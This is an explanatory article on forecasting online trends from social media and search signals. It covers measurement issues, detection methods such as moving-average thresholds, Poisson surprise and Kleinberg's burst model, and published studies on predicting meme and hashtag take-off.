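# Forecasting online trends from social media signals: methods and track record

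## What is an online trend, and what data reveal one?

An online trend is a rise in attention to a topic well above that topic's usual level. There is no agreed meaning of "well above", so each company or research team sets its own rule, and two teams can count different trends in the same week of data. The data are signals, which are counts of online activity over time, such as the number of posts per day that contain a certain phrase. Online trend forecasting uses records of what people post, search for, view and save to predict which topics will gain attention, how much they will gain, and how long they will keep it. Retailers use such forecasts to decide what to stock, and publishers use them to decide what to cover.

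### Hours, weeks, months, decades

The shortest trends last hours. Google's Trending Now page lists searches that are surging compared with the level forecast by Google's model. The page shows only the last seven days, so Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026), in *GoogleTrendArchive*, saved the list daily from November 2024 to January 2026 for 125 countries, collecting 7.6 million episodes. The median episode lasted 3.3 hours, and none lasted longer than two days. Google gave no end time for 14.8% of episodes, which the researchers counted as lasting until the end of the day, so the true durations are, if anything, shorter. Sport dominates the list. One typical entry, a Manchester United match against Bodø/Glimt, stayed up in the United States for 11.5 hours and could have been forecast from the fixture list without a social media signal.

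Memes (jokes, images or phrases that people copy and alter) usually run for days or weeks. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016), in *Do Cascades Recur?*, followed heavily reshared image memes on Facebook through 2014. They counted a day as a peak if it had at least ten reshares, at least twice the meme's daily average, and no higher day within a week before or after. Reshares also had to fall by half between peaks. The first burst lasted 6.9 days on average for memes that peaked once and 9.3 days for memes that later came back. Of all the memes, 59% had more than one burst, with about a month between the first and the second. *Temporal evolution of notoriety of Wikipedia pages with origin in social networks* (2017) found a similar duration, about one week, using visits to Wikipedia pages, but it covered only a few cases, most of them regional.

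A meme's measured lifespan depends heavily on the cutoff the researcher chooses for when it has ended. Ford, Krohn and Weninger (2021), in *Competition Dynamics in the Meme Ecosystem*, tracked 352 text memes on Reddit and treated a meme as alive while its use stayed above 0.5% of its peak. By that rule, lifespans ranged from 1 to 4,140 days. The phrase "cool story bro" was still in use at the end of 2019, ten years after it started, but by then it was essentially slang.

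A product craze plays out over months. A well-documented recent example is Labubu, a collectible doll from the Chinese company Pop Mart. Google searches for the name peaked in July 2025 and stayed low throughout 2026, according to Dazed (2026). On the Korean search engine Naver, interest fell from an index value of 100 in July 2025 to 0 by 22 October, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Labubu Resale Price Drops from 1 Million Won to 140,000 Won*. Zhu (2026), in *Can Pop Mart sustain the Labubu juggernaut as China sales cool?*, reported the company's first year-on-year fall in domestic online sales since 2024 in June 2026, eleven months after the search peak. By November, Chia (2026), in *Ele gastou R$ 275 mil em Labubus*, reported a fall in Pop Mart's revenue, and Sunny K S (2026), in *Can Pop Mart Sell Labubu Without the Hype?*, put the reported drop in the Americas at 70–75%. The eleven-month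 gap is not a reliable measure of how early searches signalled the decline, because the searches and the sales come from different countries, Pop Mart sells other toys too, and year-on-year growth stays positive as long as sales exceed those of twelve months earlier, even if they have been falling for some time.

Taste in general changes even more slowly. Northwestern University's *Bell-bottoms today, miniskirts tomorrow* (2026) describes a study of roughly 37,000 images of women's clothing dating back to 1869. The researchers measured the position of hemlines, necklines and waistlines and found that styles return about every 20 years. Their conference abstract, *Back in Fashion*, models this cycle mathematically, with designers moving away from whatever has become common but never so far that the clothes become unwearable. The cycle is less clear from the 1980s onward, when short, midi and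 floor-length dresses appear at the same time. The images come from sewing patterns and runway collections, so they show what designers offered, which may differ from what people wore.

*Mathematical modeling of trend cycle* (2023) gives fads, fashions and classics the same five stages (onset, rise, peak, decline, obsolescence) and distinguishes them by how long they last. This is a reasonable way to classify trends afterwards, but it is less useful for forecasting during the rise, when the duration is still unknown.

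### What the signals count

Counts of posts and hashtags measure public statements, and one user can make fifty of them. Users also influence each other. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017), a review of attempts to forecast offline events, compares social media users to a network of sensors, except that ordinary sensors do not react to one another. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, for example, users on Reddit and elsewhere exchanged guesses until they settled on the wrong man. A thousand posts may therefore contain far fewer than a thousand independent observations.

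Searches count people looking for something, usually in private. The reason for looking stays hidden: a safety recall and a rush to buy both push the count up. Google itself warns that a spike does not show that a topic is "popular" or "winning". Searches inside a marketplace are probably closer to a purchase. On the resale site Carousell, Labubu was once the most searched keyword in toys and games, and by July 2026 it had left the top 100, according to Yusof (2026), in *Can Labubu and Pop Mart survive the future?*

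Wikipedia page views count visits to one article, so it is clear which topic they measure. Somebody has to write the article first, however, so the newest topics are missing. Saves count people who set a picture or product aside for later, and clicks count people who opened it. Both may be better evidence of intention than searches are, but platforms hold most of the data, and outsiders see only what the platforms choose to release.

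Images are another kind of signal, because software can count a shape or pattern that has no name yet. *Fashion Forward* (2017) used a model that learned visual styles from fashion items, then plotted each style's popularity over time and sorted the curves into groups such as trending, classic, re-emerging and out of fashion. Because a style includes many garments, its curve fluctuates less than the curve of a single dress.

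### How Google Trends numbers are built

Much of the research on trends relies on Google Trends, a free website that charts interest in a search term over time but does not give the number of searches. Google takes a sample of searches, drops repeats by the same person within a short time, and divides the searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period. It then scales the results from 0 to 100, so each point on the graph is relative to the highest one, as the Google News Initiative explains in its lesson for journalists.

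Suppose, for example, that in three successive weeks a small craft brand attracts 20, 50 and 40 of every million searches, while a famous brand attracts 2,000, 5,000 and 4,000. A user who requests them separately gets 40, 100 and 80 for both, so separate requests cannot be used to compare volume. A user who requests them together gets 40, 100 and 80 for the famous brand and 0.4, 1 and 0.8 for the small one, and rounding then removes most of the variation in the small brand's values. Past values can also change when new data arrive. If the craft brand reaches 100 per million in the fourth week, the next download for that brand alone will show its first three weeks as 20, 50 and 40.

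Google shows a term with too few searches as 0, so a zero may mean that few people searched for it or that nobody did. In *SignalAudit-QD* (Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), eight of 20 American search terms related to AI had zeros in at least half of the months before the test period. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, which can look like a small spike in rare terms. Naver's index likewise sets the busiest day to 100, so Labubu's 0 in October 2025 shows that searches collapsed relative to July, but not how many Koreans were still searching.

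Google (2025) has begun to fix the scaling problem. In July 2025 it opened a test version of an API that keeps one scale across requests and covers the previous five years. Google admitted only a limited number of testers, and the data still measure relative interest. The ordinary website still has the scaling problem, and downloading the same weeks twice can return somewhat different values.

### From a raw count to a usable series

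Measuring a trend starts with choosing which words to track. According to Google's tips for users, a plain term in Google Trends covers only that wording, while a "topic" combines spellings, misspellings, languages and alternative names. Researchers studying posts have to assemble such a list themselves. Ford and colleagues matched exact text, so their count misses reworded memes. For pictures, Cheng and colleagues used software to group near-identical copies, on average more than a thousand per meme. This grouping affects the result considerably, since 59% of memes had a second burst when all their copies were pooled, compared with only 18% of individual image copies.

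Homonyms and spam can also distort search counts. Urman and colleagues found "gemini" trending in 116 countries and took it to mean Google's AI system. They are very likely right, but Gemini is also a star sign, and a raw count combines searches for both. Researchers usually handle this by requiring or excluding accompanying words, such as "app" or "horoscope". Spam is harder to remove completely. Google filters out most automated searches but says it may deliberately keep some in the data, because removing them would show the senders that they had been detected.

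Then the count needs a divisor, since platforms grow. Ford and colleagues picked 5,000 random words from Reddit and counted how often they appeared each day. Their measure for a meme *m* on day *t* is

F_m(t) / B(t),

where F_m(t) is the number of times the meme appears and B(t) is the total for the 5,000 background words. If a meme goes from 100 uses to 300 while the background goes from one million to three million, its count has tripled and its share has not moved. This is roughly what happened to memes as a whole. Their raw number rose steeply between 2010 and 2020, but after the division it had almost no relationship with time (a correlation of 0.03). The boom was Reddit's.

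Finally, some searches rise at the same time every year. Trending Now flagged "new year's eve" in 120 countries and "earth day" in 115. To remove a seasonal pattern, an analyst can divide each value by a factor for the time of year. Say a swimwear term averages 50 over the year and 80 in June, which makes the June factor 80/50 = 1.6. A reading of 96 this June becomes 96/1.6 = 60, or 20% above the usual level. Without this step, the method would flag the term every June. Estimating the factor takes several years of data, which don't exist for a new toy.

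### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is a statement, fixed in advance, about a value or event that comes after the last data used to make it. The terms below are the basic vocabulary for judging forecasts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Time between the last data used and the moment the forecast is about | Data end on 31 March and the forecast is for 30 April: 30 days |
| Baseline | A simple forecast that a method must beat to show it adds anything | A shop sold 200 scarves last December, so it expects 200 this December |
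| Persistence forecast | The baseline that the next value will equal the latest one | The index is 40 this month, so the forecast for next month is 40 |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the misses, ignoring their direction | Misses of +2, −4 and +6 points: (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4 |
| Precision | Share of alarms that were right | 30 alarms, 15 of them right: 50% |
| Recall | Share of real trends that the alarms caught | 20 real trends, 15 of them caught: 75% |
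| Skill | 1 minus model error divided by baseline error | Model error 3, baseline error 4: 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 |

A skill of 0 means the model did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it did worse. The same model can have a positive or negative skill depending on the baseline. Rafe and colleagues forecast their 20 terms one month ahead for 2020 to 2023. An earlier project had picked the terms by hand, so they do not represent searches in general. Persistence, which repeats last month's value, missed by 2.953 index points on average. A ridge regression, a statistical model that here used each term's own past values and the time of year, missed by 3.150, which is a skill of about −0.07. Repeating the value from twelve months earlier missed by 5.347. Against that baseline, the same regression has a skill of 0.41, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a 41% cut in error even though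 the model did worse than persistence.

Accuracy can be similarly misleading when trends are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate topics go on to trend, a base rate of 2%. A method that never raises an alarm is right about the other 980, so it is 98% accurate even though it predicts none of the trends. The alarms in the table have a precision of 50%, which is 25 times what picking topics at random would achieve.

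These measures mean little unless the test uses data that played no part in building the model. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2018), in *Data Analytics Applications for Streaming Data From Social Media*, searched the literature on Twitter and Facebook for papers that mention cross-validation or resampling, two standard ways to run such a test, and found that only a small fraction did. A keyword search misses studies that used these methods without naming them, but older accuracy claims in this field still deserve some suspicion.

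### The four forecasting tasks

Forecasters try to predict four things about a topic: whether it will take off, how large it will grow, when it will fade, and whether sales will follow. These are predictions about the future, whereas a nowcast estimates a present value before the official figure is published. Take-off forecasts are yes-or-no predictions, so they can be scored by precision and recall and compared with the base rate. Forecasts of size and fading are naturally scored by their average error, in posts for size and in days for fading.

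The same data can predict one thing about a trend well and another poorly. Cheng and colleagues used information from a Facebook meme's first burst to predict whether it would return during the year of data, whether the new burst would be larger or smaller, and when it would come. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.89 for whether the meme would return, 0.78 for the relative size of the new burst and 0.58 for its timing. These memes had already been popular once, and predicting their return is surely easier than spotting an unknown meme.

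A shop already has its own sales records, so a signal used to forecast sales should also be judged by its incremental value, which is how much the forecast error falls when the signal is added to a model that already uses the other available data. If a model using only past sales and prices misses by an average of 100 units, and adding search data lowers that to 95, the searches have reduced the error by 5%, however closely they seem to track sales.

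Whether a signal improves a forecast probably depends on what the people producing it know. One study that Phillips and colleagues reviewed used social media to predict when football matches would take place, to within eight hours and up to six days ahead. Another tried to predict the winners at the 2014 World Cup and did no better than chance in the early matches. Fans know when they are going to a match but not who will win it. Similarly, a search by someone who wants to buy a doll is evidence about sales, but the search count also includes people who have just read about the doll's absurd resale price and may not intend to buy one.

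## How does detecting a trend differ from forecasting it?

Detection, nowcasting and forecasting differ in whether the event has happened and whether the data to check the claim is available. Suppose an analyst is studying demand for a running shoe on the evening of 31 March. "Mentions of this shoe are well above their usual level" is a detection, because the rise has begun and the analyst has the data to check it. "The maker sold about 40,000 pairs in March" is a nowcast, because the sales have happened but the maker won't publish the figure until May. Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate current flu levels before the official figures came out, was also a nowcast. "Mentions will be higher on 30 April than they are today" is a forecast, because nobody can check it until 30 April.

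People often use a detection as if it were a forecast. A shop that orders more shoes because mentions have jumped assumes the interest will last until the shoes arrive. Twitter's *Trend detection in a messaging platform*, a patent based on a 2015 application, distinguishes a "pulse", where the count rises and then returns to normal, from a "mean shift", where it stays at the new level. The two can look identical on the first day. The shop needs a mean shift, or at least a long pulse, but many online trends last only hours.

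Forecasting attention to scheduled events, such as football matches, does not require detection. Twitter's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2016) puts events that users expect in a separate category.

### Moving averages and thresholds

Most detection rules compare a topic's current count with an expected count and raise an alarm when the difference is large enough. Subasic and Castillo (2010) noted that there was no standard test for bursts in search queries, and chose a method that favoured precision over recall.

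A simple rule uses a moving average, which is the average count over the last few days:

alarm if MA(t) > m + k × s,

where MA(t) is the moving average on day *t*, m is the mean of past moving averages, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. The analyst chooses k. Akasaki (2025), in *Predicting Cross-lingual Trends in Microblogs*, used a seven-day average and k = 1.5 to label trends on X, the platform formerly called Twitter. These settings came from work by Vlachos and colleagues in 2004. Akasaki also required a minimum number of posts, to keep out minor topics.

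Suppose a topic's past seven-day averages have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The rule then raises an alarm above 100 + 1.5 × 20 = 130. Mentions stay at 100 a day for a week and then start to rise.

| Day of the rise | Mentions that day | 7-day average | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 101.4 | No |
| 2 | 120 | 104.3 | No |
| 3 | 140 | 110.0 | No |
| 4 | 170 | 120.0 | No |
| 5 | 210 | 135.7 | Yes |

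The alarm comes on the fifth day, when daily mentions have already doubled. The seven-day average still includes two days from before the rise. Using daily counts would not necessarily trigger the alarm sooner, because single days vary more than weekly averages. If daily counts were independent of each other, their standard deviation would be about 20 × √7 = 53. The threshold would then be 179, which the daily count would also first cross on day five. A lower k would trigger the alarm earlier, but ordinary fluctuations would also trigger it more often.

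The average also falls slowly. If mentions fell back to 100 on day six, the seven-day average would stay above 130 until day nine, so the rule would indicate a trend for four days after it had ended.

Akasaki applied the rule to archived posts, where the mean and standard deviation can include days after the alarm. This is fine for labelling old trends, but a live system has only data up to the present, so it might raise the alarm on a different day.

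### Poisson surprise

The threshold rule needs a record of how much a topic has varied. The Poisson distribution makes do with the expected count alone. It describes counts that arise when many people each have a small, independent chance of posting. If the expected number of posts is ν, the probability of exactly c posts is

P(c; ν) = ν^c × e^(−ν) / c!

Adding up these probabilities for the observed count and every higher count gives the chance of seeing at least that many posts if there is no trend. The conference slides *Detecting novel anomalies in Twitter* propose an alarm whenever this chance falls below a chosen level. The negative logarithm of the chance is called the surprise, so rarer counts have a higher surprise. A count 30% above average is harder to explain as luck when the topic usually gets more posts. If a topic that averages 10 posts an hour gets 13, the chance is about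 21% and the surprise, with logarithms to base 10, is 0.7. If a topic that averages 100 gets 130, the chance is about 0.2% and the surprise is 2.6.

The result depends on where the expected count comes from. Twitter's simplest version used the count from the previous interval, but people post less at night, so an ordinary morning can look like a burst. A corrected version used the average for the same hour on earlier days. On hourly counts of posts containing "#scotus", a hashtag for the US Supreme Court, this correction generally lowered the scores but raised the score at the start of a real spike. Old spikes stay in the average, and Twitter expected them to cause more false alarms, although a higher average should, if anything, hide real rises.

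A more basic problem is that posts are not independent, since users repost and answer each other. Real counts therefore tend to vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. Twitter acknowledged that a score expected by chance 1% of the time would not occur at exactly that rate in real data. The conference slides describe the test as highly sensitive and suggest trying a negative binomial distribution, which permits more variation. Interval length also matters, since short intervals gave faster alarms but lower precision in Twitter's tests.

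Twitter's own list of trends used a similar comparison of observed and expected counts. Fedoryszak, Frederick and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Event Detection on Social Data Streams*, gave the expected count of a name or hashtag *e* in a place *d* as

E(d, e) = N_s(d) / N_l(d) × N_l(d, e),

where N_s is a count over a short recent period and N_l is a count over a long one. Say London produced 1,000,000 counted names and hashtags over the long period and 20,000 over the short one, a ratio of 0.02. A hashtag that appeared 500 times over the long period should then have appeared about 10 times over the short one. If it appeared 80 times, it was eight times as common as expected. The ratio falls when London goes to sleep, so the formula partly corrects for the time of day. Before counting, Twitter removed low-quality posts and limited how much any one user could add to a trend.

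### Kleinberg's two-state model

Posts about a topic often arrive in flurries with pauses between them, and a simple rule can split one long burst into many short ones. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, dealt with this problem while looking for a better way to organise a large collection of personal email. The two-state version of the model assumes that a stream of messages is always in either an ordinary state or a burst state. Messages arrive at an average rate of α₀ in the ordinary state and at a higher rate of α₁ in the burst state. In state *i*, the gap x between one message and the next has the probability density

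f_i(x) = α_i × e^(−α_i × x).

The model then assigns a state to every gap so as to make the total cost as small as possible:

cost = b × ln((1 − p) / p) + Σ [−ln f_i(x)],

where b is the number of switches between states, p is the chance of a switch from one message to the next, and the sum covers all the gaps. The sum is low when the states match the gaps well. The term with b makes each switch expensive (as long as p is below one half), so a single short gap is not enough to start a burst.

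For example, suppose messages normally arrive once an hour and twice an hour in a burst, with p = 0.1, and then start arriving every 15 minutes. Each 15-minute gap adds a penalty of 0.25 in the ordinary state and 2 × 0.25 − ln 2 = −0.19 in the burst state, a difference of about 0.443. Switching to the burst state adds a penalty of ln 9 = 2.197. Four gaps are too few to offset this, but five reduce the total penalty by 2.216, so the model switches only after the fifth gap, when 75 minutes have passed. It then assigns all five gaps to the burst and puts the burst's start at the beginning of the first gap.

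This makes the model good at dating bursts afterwards, but its start dates are a poor guide to how early anyone could have detected them. *kleinberg*, Binder's documentation for a software version of the model, defines the start of a burst as the time of the event before the change of state, so that the burst includes the first short gap. In the example, a researcher who treated the fitted start as the alarm time would date the alarm 75 minutes too early.

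Kleinberg also adapted the model to items that arrive in batches, which is closer to daily counts of posts. This version uses the share of items in each batch that contain a word. In the titles of database conference papers from 1975 to 2001, "mining", "web" and "xml" were among the words whose bursts had not ended by the last conference. The model detected these bursts but did not estimate how long they would continue. It also detected bursts for "data" and "base" in the late 1970s, largely because authors were still writing "database" as two words.

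Kleinberg set the ordinary rate to the average over the whole sequence and let the user choose how much faster the burst rate should be. Tatti's *Discovering bursts revisited* calls both choices suboptimal. In live use, the average isn't available because part of the sequence is still to come. Even so, Twitter built on the approach. Gradient Flow's *Pattern-detection and Twitter’s Streaming API* quotes the company describing its burst scores for images and news in search as an extension of Kleinberg's work.

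### Nikolov's comparison with past trends

In *Trend or No Trend*, a master's thesis at MIT, Nikolov (2012) detected trends on Twitter by comparing a topic's recent curve with the curves of past topics that had trended and past topics that had not, instead of setting a rule for how large a rise must be.

Nikolov counted the posts about each topic in two-minute intervals, using a 10% sample of public tweets. Nikolov then divided each count by the topic's total, exaggerated sudden jumps, smoothed the curve and took its logarithm. Without these steps, a common word such as "city" would look more important than a small topic that had just started growing quickly.

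The detector then takes the last 3 hours and 50 minutes of the topic's curve and slides it along each seven-hour reference curve to find the closest match. The distance d is the sum of the squared differences at that position. Each reference curve casts a vote with weight e^(−γd), where γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score is

R = (sum of the weights of trending curves) / (sum of the weights of non-trending curves),

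and the detector raises an alarm if R is above 1. With γ = 10, for instance, trending curves at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 have weights of 0.368 and 0.050, and non-trending curves at 0.2 and 0.5 have weights of 0.135 and 0.007. R is then 0.418 / 0.142 = 2.9, so the topic sets off an alarm. The closest curve provides most of the vote.

In the main result, the detector caught 95% of the trending topics and raised false alarms for 4% of the others. It detected trends before Twitter labeled them 79% of the time, by an average of 1.43 hours, and after Twitter labeled them the other 21% of the time, by an average of 1.00 hours. Across all these cases, it was about 55 minutes ahead of Twitter on average.

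These figures come from one of more than a thousand settings that Nikolov tried, and Nikolov did not test the chosen setting on a further group of topics. Across all settings with a true positive rate above 75% and a false positive rate below 25%, only 40% of detections came before Twitter's label. The headline result therefore probably overstates somewhat how well the method works.

The choice of topics also made the test easier than detecting trends live on Twitter. Nikolov selected 500 topics that trended in June 2012, reached the top three on Twitter's list, and had first and last appearances 30 minutes to 24 hours apart. The 500 non-trending topics were random phrases from tweets, such as "tweetin", excluding any that overlapped with a trend. Half of the topics served as reference curves and half as test cases. Topics that trended but peaked below third place were in neither group, although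 these borderline cases are surely among the hardest to classify.

For each trending topic, Nikolov ran the detector on the 14 hours centred on its first appearance on Twitter's list. For each non-trending phrase, he used a random 14-hour period. The 4% is therefore the chance of a false alarm in 14 hours, and June contains 51 such periods. If each period carried an independent 4% risk, about 88% of the non-trending phrases would set off at least one false alarm during the month. The true share would probably be lower, because the more erratic phrases would account for many of the alarms. Nikolov also appears to have divided each curve by the topic's total for the whole month, which a live system would not know in advance.

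### Early compared with what?

Lead time is how long before a given event a detector raises an alarm, so it depends on which event you measure from. Suppose a footballer scores at 20:00, a detector raises an alarm at 20:20, and the player's name appears on the platform's trending list at 21:00. The alarm has a lead time of 40 minutes relative to the listing, but it comes 20 minutes after the goal.

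In one of Nikolov's examples, Danny Welbeck scored for England against Sweden at Euro 2012, and Twitter users reacted immediately. No count of posts from before the goal could have forecast that reaction. Discussion of "#Barclays", by contrast, grew over a whole day after a call for a criminal investigation of the bank, which left more time to detect the trend early. Nikolov found that fast-spreading topics were generally harder to detect early.

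Twitter's list also came from a detection algorithm with its own delay. The list held only ten topics, so a rising topic could be left out while others filled it. Beating the list may therefore mean detecting a rise that is already under way sooner than Twitter did. When Twitter tested Nikolov's method with 500 trending and 500 non-trending reference curves, it plotted the score for one of the trending topics. The score climbed soon after the spike in posts, and Twitter attributed the lag to smoothing. One curve cannot establish the usual timing, but in this case the method detected the spike rather than forecasting it.

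Akasaki set a task closer to forecasting. The model used up to a month of data on a topic that had begun to trend on X in English or Japanese, and predicted whether the topic would later trend in the other language. Of 1,234 English-language trends in the 2022 test data, 259 went on to trend in Japanese, a base rate of 21%. The model's positive predictions had a precision of 63%, about three times the base rate, and a recall of 61%. Results from Japanese to English were similar. Predicting when a topic would cross over was harder, especially when the delay was longer than a week.

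Akasaki's sample included only topics with linked Wikipedia articles in both languages. This leaves out many local topics that never spread, so the 21% is probably too high for trends in general.

### False alarms when trends are rare

Half of the topics in Nikolov's test had trended. With that mix, a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 4% give a precision of 96%. On a real platform, a much smaller share of topics trend. Suppose 1 topic in 1,000 trends and the detector checks 100,000 topics with the same error rates.

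| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic trends | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Topic does not trend | 3,996 | 95,904 | 99,900 |
| Total | 4,091 | 95,909 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 4,091 alarms are right, a precision of about 2.3%. This is still 23 times better than picking topics at random. To make half of the alarms right while still catching 95% of trends, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% instead of 4%.

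The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate may be lower. Fedoryszak and colleagues described a stream with millions of names and hashtags a minute. Many of these are repeats, but even so, very few can reach a list of ten. An analyst can raise the base rate by dropping phrases that are unlikely to matter, but this risks dropping a name that nobody has heard of yet.

However, an editor doesn't have to act on every alarm. They could sort the 4,091 alarms by score and check the top 40. If ten of those turned out to be real trends, the editor would have ten possible stories, which could easily justify the time spent on 30 quick checks that found no trend. Some of the false alarms might be useful too. Nikolov's detector flagged "redsn0w", a tool for getting around Apple's restrictions on its devices, when a new version came out. The topic never made Twitter's trending list, but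 a technology reporter might still have wanted to know about it.

This argument works only if real trends tend to have the highest scores. Forty alarms picked at random from the 4,091 would contain about one real trend. Nikolov reported error rates for yes-or-no alarms, which do not show how many of the top 40 would be right. Stricter settings did not reliably solve the problem. Nikolov's group of settings with few false alarms and low recall averaged a true positive rate of 27% and a false positive rate of 2%, which gives a precision of 1.3% if 1 topic in 1,000 trends. A fair test of a shortlist would fix its length in advance, count the real trends on it, and compare the result with a simple ranking by recent growth.

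Platforms already use ranked lists. The Twitter system that Fedoryszak and colleagues described, for example, kept the highest-scoring trends for each location. But a top-ten list fills up even on a quiet day, so a topic can appear on it without being unusually large.

The major public trend lists, including Google's Trending Now, still report topics that are already rising. X chooses trends for each language with a proprietary algorithm and does not publish the data behind it, according to Akasaki. Researchers therefore cannot easily repeat Nikolov's comparison with X's current system.

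## Can a topic's take-off be predicted before it happens?

Forecasters can pick out topics that are several times more likely than average to take off, but most of their methods work only after a topic has begun to spread. With these methods, they predict a later, larger step in its spread, such as a jump from ten tweets a minute to more than fifty, or a trend's arrival in another language.

### Early growth and other evidence

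Forecasters look at how fast a topic is growing, who is posting about it, whether it has reached separate communities, how people word their posts, and how much interest it attracts elsewhere, such as on Wikipedia.

How quickly an item gains its first users is usually the most useful signal of its later popularity. In *Predictability of Popularity*, Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016) followed songs on Last.fm, photos on Flickr, books on Goodreads and links on Twitter that had each attracted five users. They predicted whether an item would be more popular than the median item 28 days after its first user (10 days on Twitter). Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their full model was right 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the site. A model using only the time an item took to reach its fifth user was right more than 70% of the time on every site. Most of the items ended with fewer than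 20 users, so an item could beat the median without coming close to going viral.

The other evidence was weaker and less consistent. A growth model trained on one site lost at most about five percentage points of accuracy on another, but models that used only the early users' characteristics, connections and tastes transferred badly. When trained on Last.fm and Flickr, they were right 46% and 44% of the time on Twitter, which is worse than guessing. When Shulman and colleagues compared only items that had reached five users in about the same time, accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites they could test. Much of the model's apparent skill came from the tendency of items that gain users quickly at first to end up more popular.

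A topic that starts fast won't necessarily take off. Glass and Colbaugh (2010), in *Toward Emerging Topic Detection for Business Intelligence*, studied quoted phrases that circulated in news and blogs in late 2008. Phrases that eventually reached at least 1,000 posts took a median of 18.5 hours to get their first five, compared with 10.1 hours for phrases that ended with 100 posts or fewer. The emotion and sentiment of the surrounding text were also weak predictors, separating the two groups with 66.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

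Glass and Colbaugh also looked for websites that repeatedly mentioned successful phrases early. About 2,400 sites were early for at least one of 50 successful phrases, and 33 were early more often than chance would explain, at the 5% significance level. A 5% test on 2,400 sites could pass as many as 120 by chance, so some of the 33 may have been early only by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the few that were early on more than half of the phrases, but the list includes CNN, Yahoo and the Washington Post, which cover almost everything. A mention counted as early if it came in the first 3% of a phrase's life, which is about five days for a phrase that lasts six months, so early mentions can be identified with certainty only after the phrase has died out.

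### Spread across communities

In this research, a community is a group of users with many links to each other and few to outsiders. In *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013) gave two reasons why a topic can stay within one. Some people adopt a topic only after several friends have, which happens easily in a tight group and rarely outside it. Members of a group also tend to share a language and tastes, so a joke they all like may mean nothing to anyone else. Fifty tweets from ten unrelated groups are therefore a better sign of wide appeal than fifty from one fan club, which reveal little about how outsiders will react. Each group also gives the topic a new set of people to reach.

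One way to measure this spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p_c × ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of the topic's tweets that come from community *c*. If 40 of the first 50 tweets come from one community and 10 from another, H is 0.50. If five communities produce 10 each, H is 1.61.

Weng and colleagues tested the idea on new hashtags in a 10% sample of English-language tweets from March and April 2012, using only the first 50 tweets for each hashtag. They counted a hashtag as viral if it gained more users than 90% of the others, so guessing would have a precision of 10%. Their model was about seven times as precise as guessing, which implies a precision of about 70%. It was also more than three times as precise as a version without the community measures. However, that version also left out the speed of the first 50 tweets, so it is unclear from this comparison whether community measures improve predictions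 based on early growth.

Glass and Colbaugh's test does include growth. They had concluded from a mathematical model of diffusion that early spread across communities should predict success better than the early number of posts, and they tested this on 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful phrases. Accuracy was 83.5% with 12 hours of data, 91.5% with 24 hours and 97.5% with five days. The number of communities reached was the most useful measure each time, ahead of the number of posts and the rate of posting. At 12 hours, more than half of the successful phrases had fewer than five posts, so the predictions at that point came before most of them had taken off.

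The sample made the task much easier than it would be in practice. Half of the phrases were successes, and Glass and Colbaugh left out every phrase that ended with between 101 and 999 posts, which are the kind a forecaster would struggle with. Both teams also used cross-validation. They trained on nine tenths of the cases, tested on the remaining tenth, and rotated until every case had been in the test. Because the split ignores dates, the model can be trained on topics that appeared after the one it is predicting.

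*On the Role of Conductance, Geography and Topology in Predicting Hashtag Virality* (2015) describes finding communities in a large network as requiring a prohibitive amount of computing. It instead uses measures that require less, including geographical spread and conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. Another difficulty is that hashtags do not always pass from friend to friend. *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter* argues that hashtags depend more on broadcasting than chains of retweets do. If a television presenter reads out a hashtag, it can appear in fifty communities at once, and that spread reflects the programme's audience more than users persuading each other.

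### Predicting hashtag bursts

Kong, Mei and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Bursts and Popularity of Hashtags in Real-Time*, set a test closer to live use. They counted tweets for every hashtag minute by minute in a 10% sample of Twitter. A hashtag became a candidate, or "active", when it collected more than 50 tweets in five minutes. It burst if, within 24 hours of becoming active, its count for a single minute exceeded

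max(C₁ + 50, 1.5 × C₁),

where C₁ is the count in the first minute the hashtag appeared. A hashtag that started with one tweet would need more than 51 in a minute. It could become active at an average of just over ten a minute, so the forecast is about a further rise of roughly five times.

Kong and colleagues trained their model on tweets from November 2012 to January 2013 and tested it on March 2013. They reported F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). F1 is 1 for a perfect forecast and low if either precision or recall is low.

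| Time since becoming active | Share of eventual bursts already begun | F1 for the rest | F1 without the shape of the count over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30% | 0.326 | 0.308 |
| 15 minutes | 51% | 0.372 | 0.334 |
| 30 minutes | 68% | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| 1 hour | 81% | 0.360 | 0.242 |
| 3 hours | 93% | 0.290 | 0.147 |
| 6 hours | 95% | 0.250 | 0.069 |

An F1 of 0.372 is equivalent to precision and recall both being about 37%. Kong and colleagues did not publish precision and recall separately, nor a simple baseline, but we can calculate a baseline for the six-hour forecast. By then, only 0.8% of the remaining candidates were still going to burst. Flagging every remaining candidate would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 0.8% and an F1 of 0.016. The model's F1 of 0.250 is far better, but still too low to act on its predictions without checking them.

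Correct predictions made five minutes after a hashtag became active came 55 minutes before the burst on average. The lead time probably varied widely, since 30% of the hashtags that burst after the five-minute mark did so within the next ten minutes. Kong and colleagues opened their paper with the false report of explosions at the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's account in April 2013. The report briefly knocked more than 100 points off the Dow Jones index. News like that might well burst before any forecast could be made, as 30% of bursting hashtags did within five minutes of becoming active.

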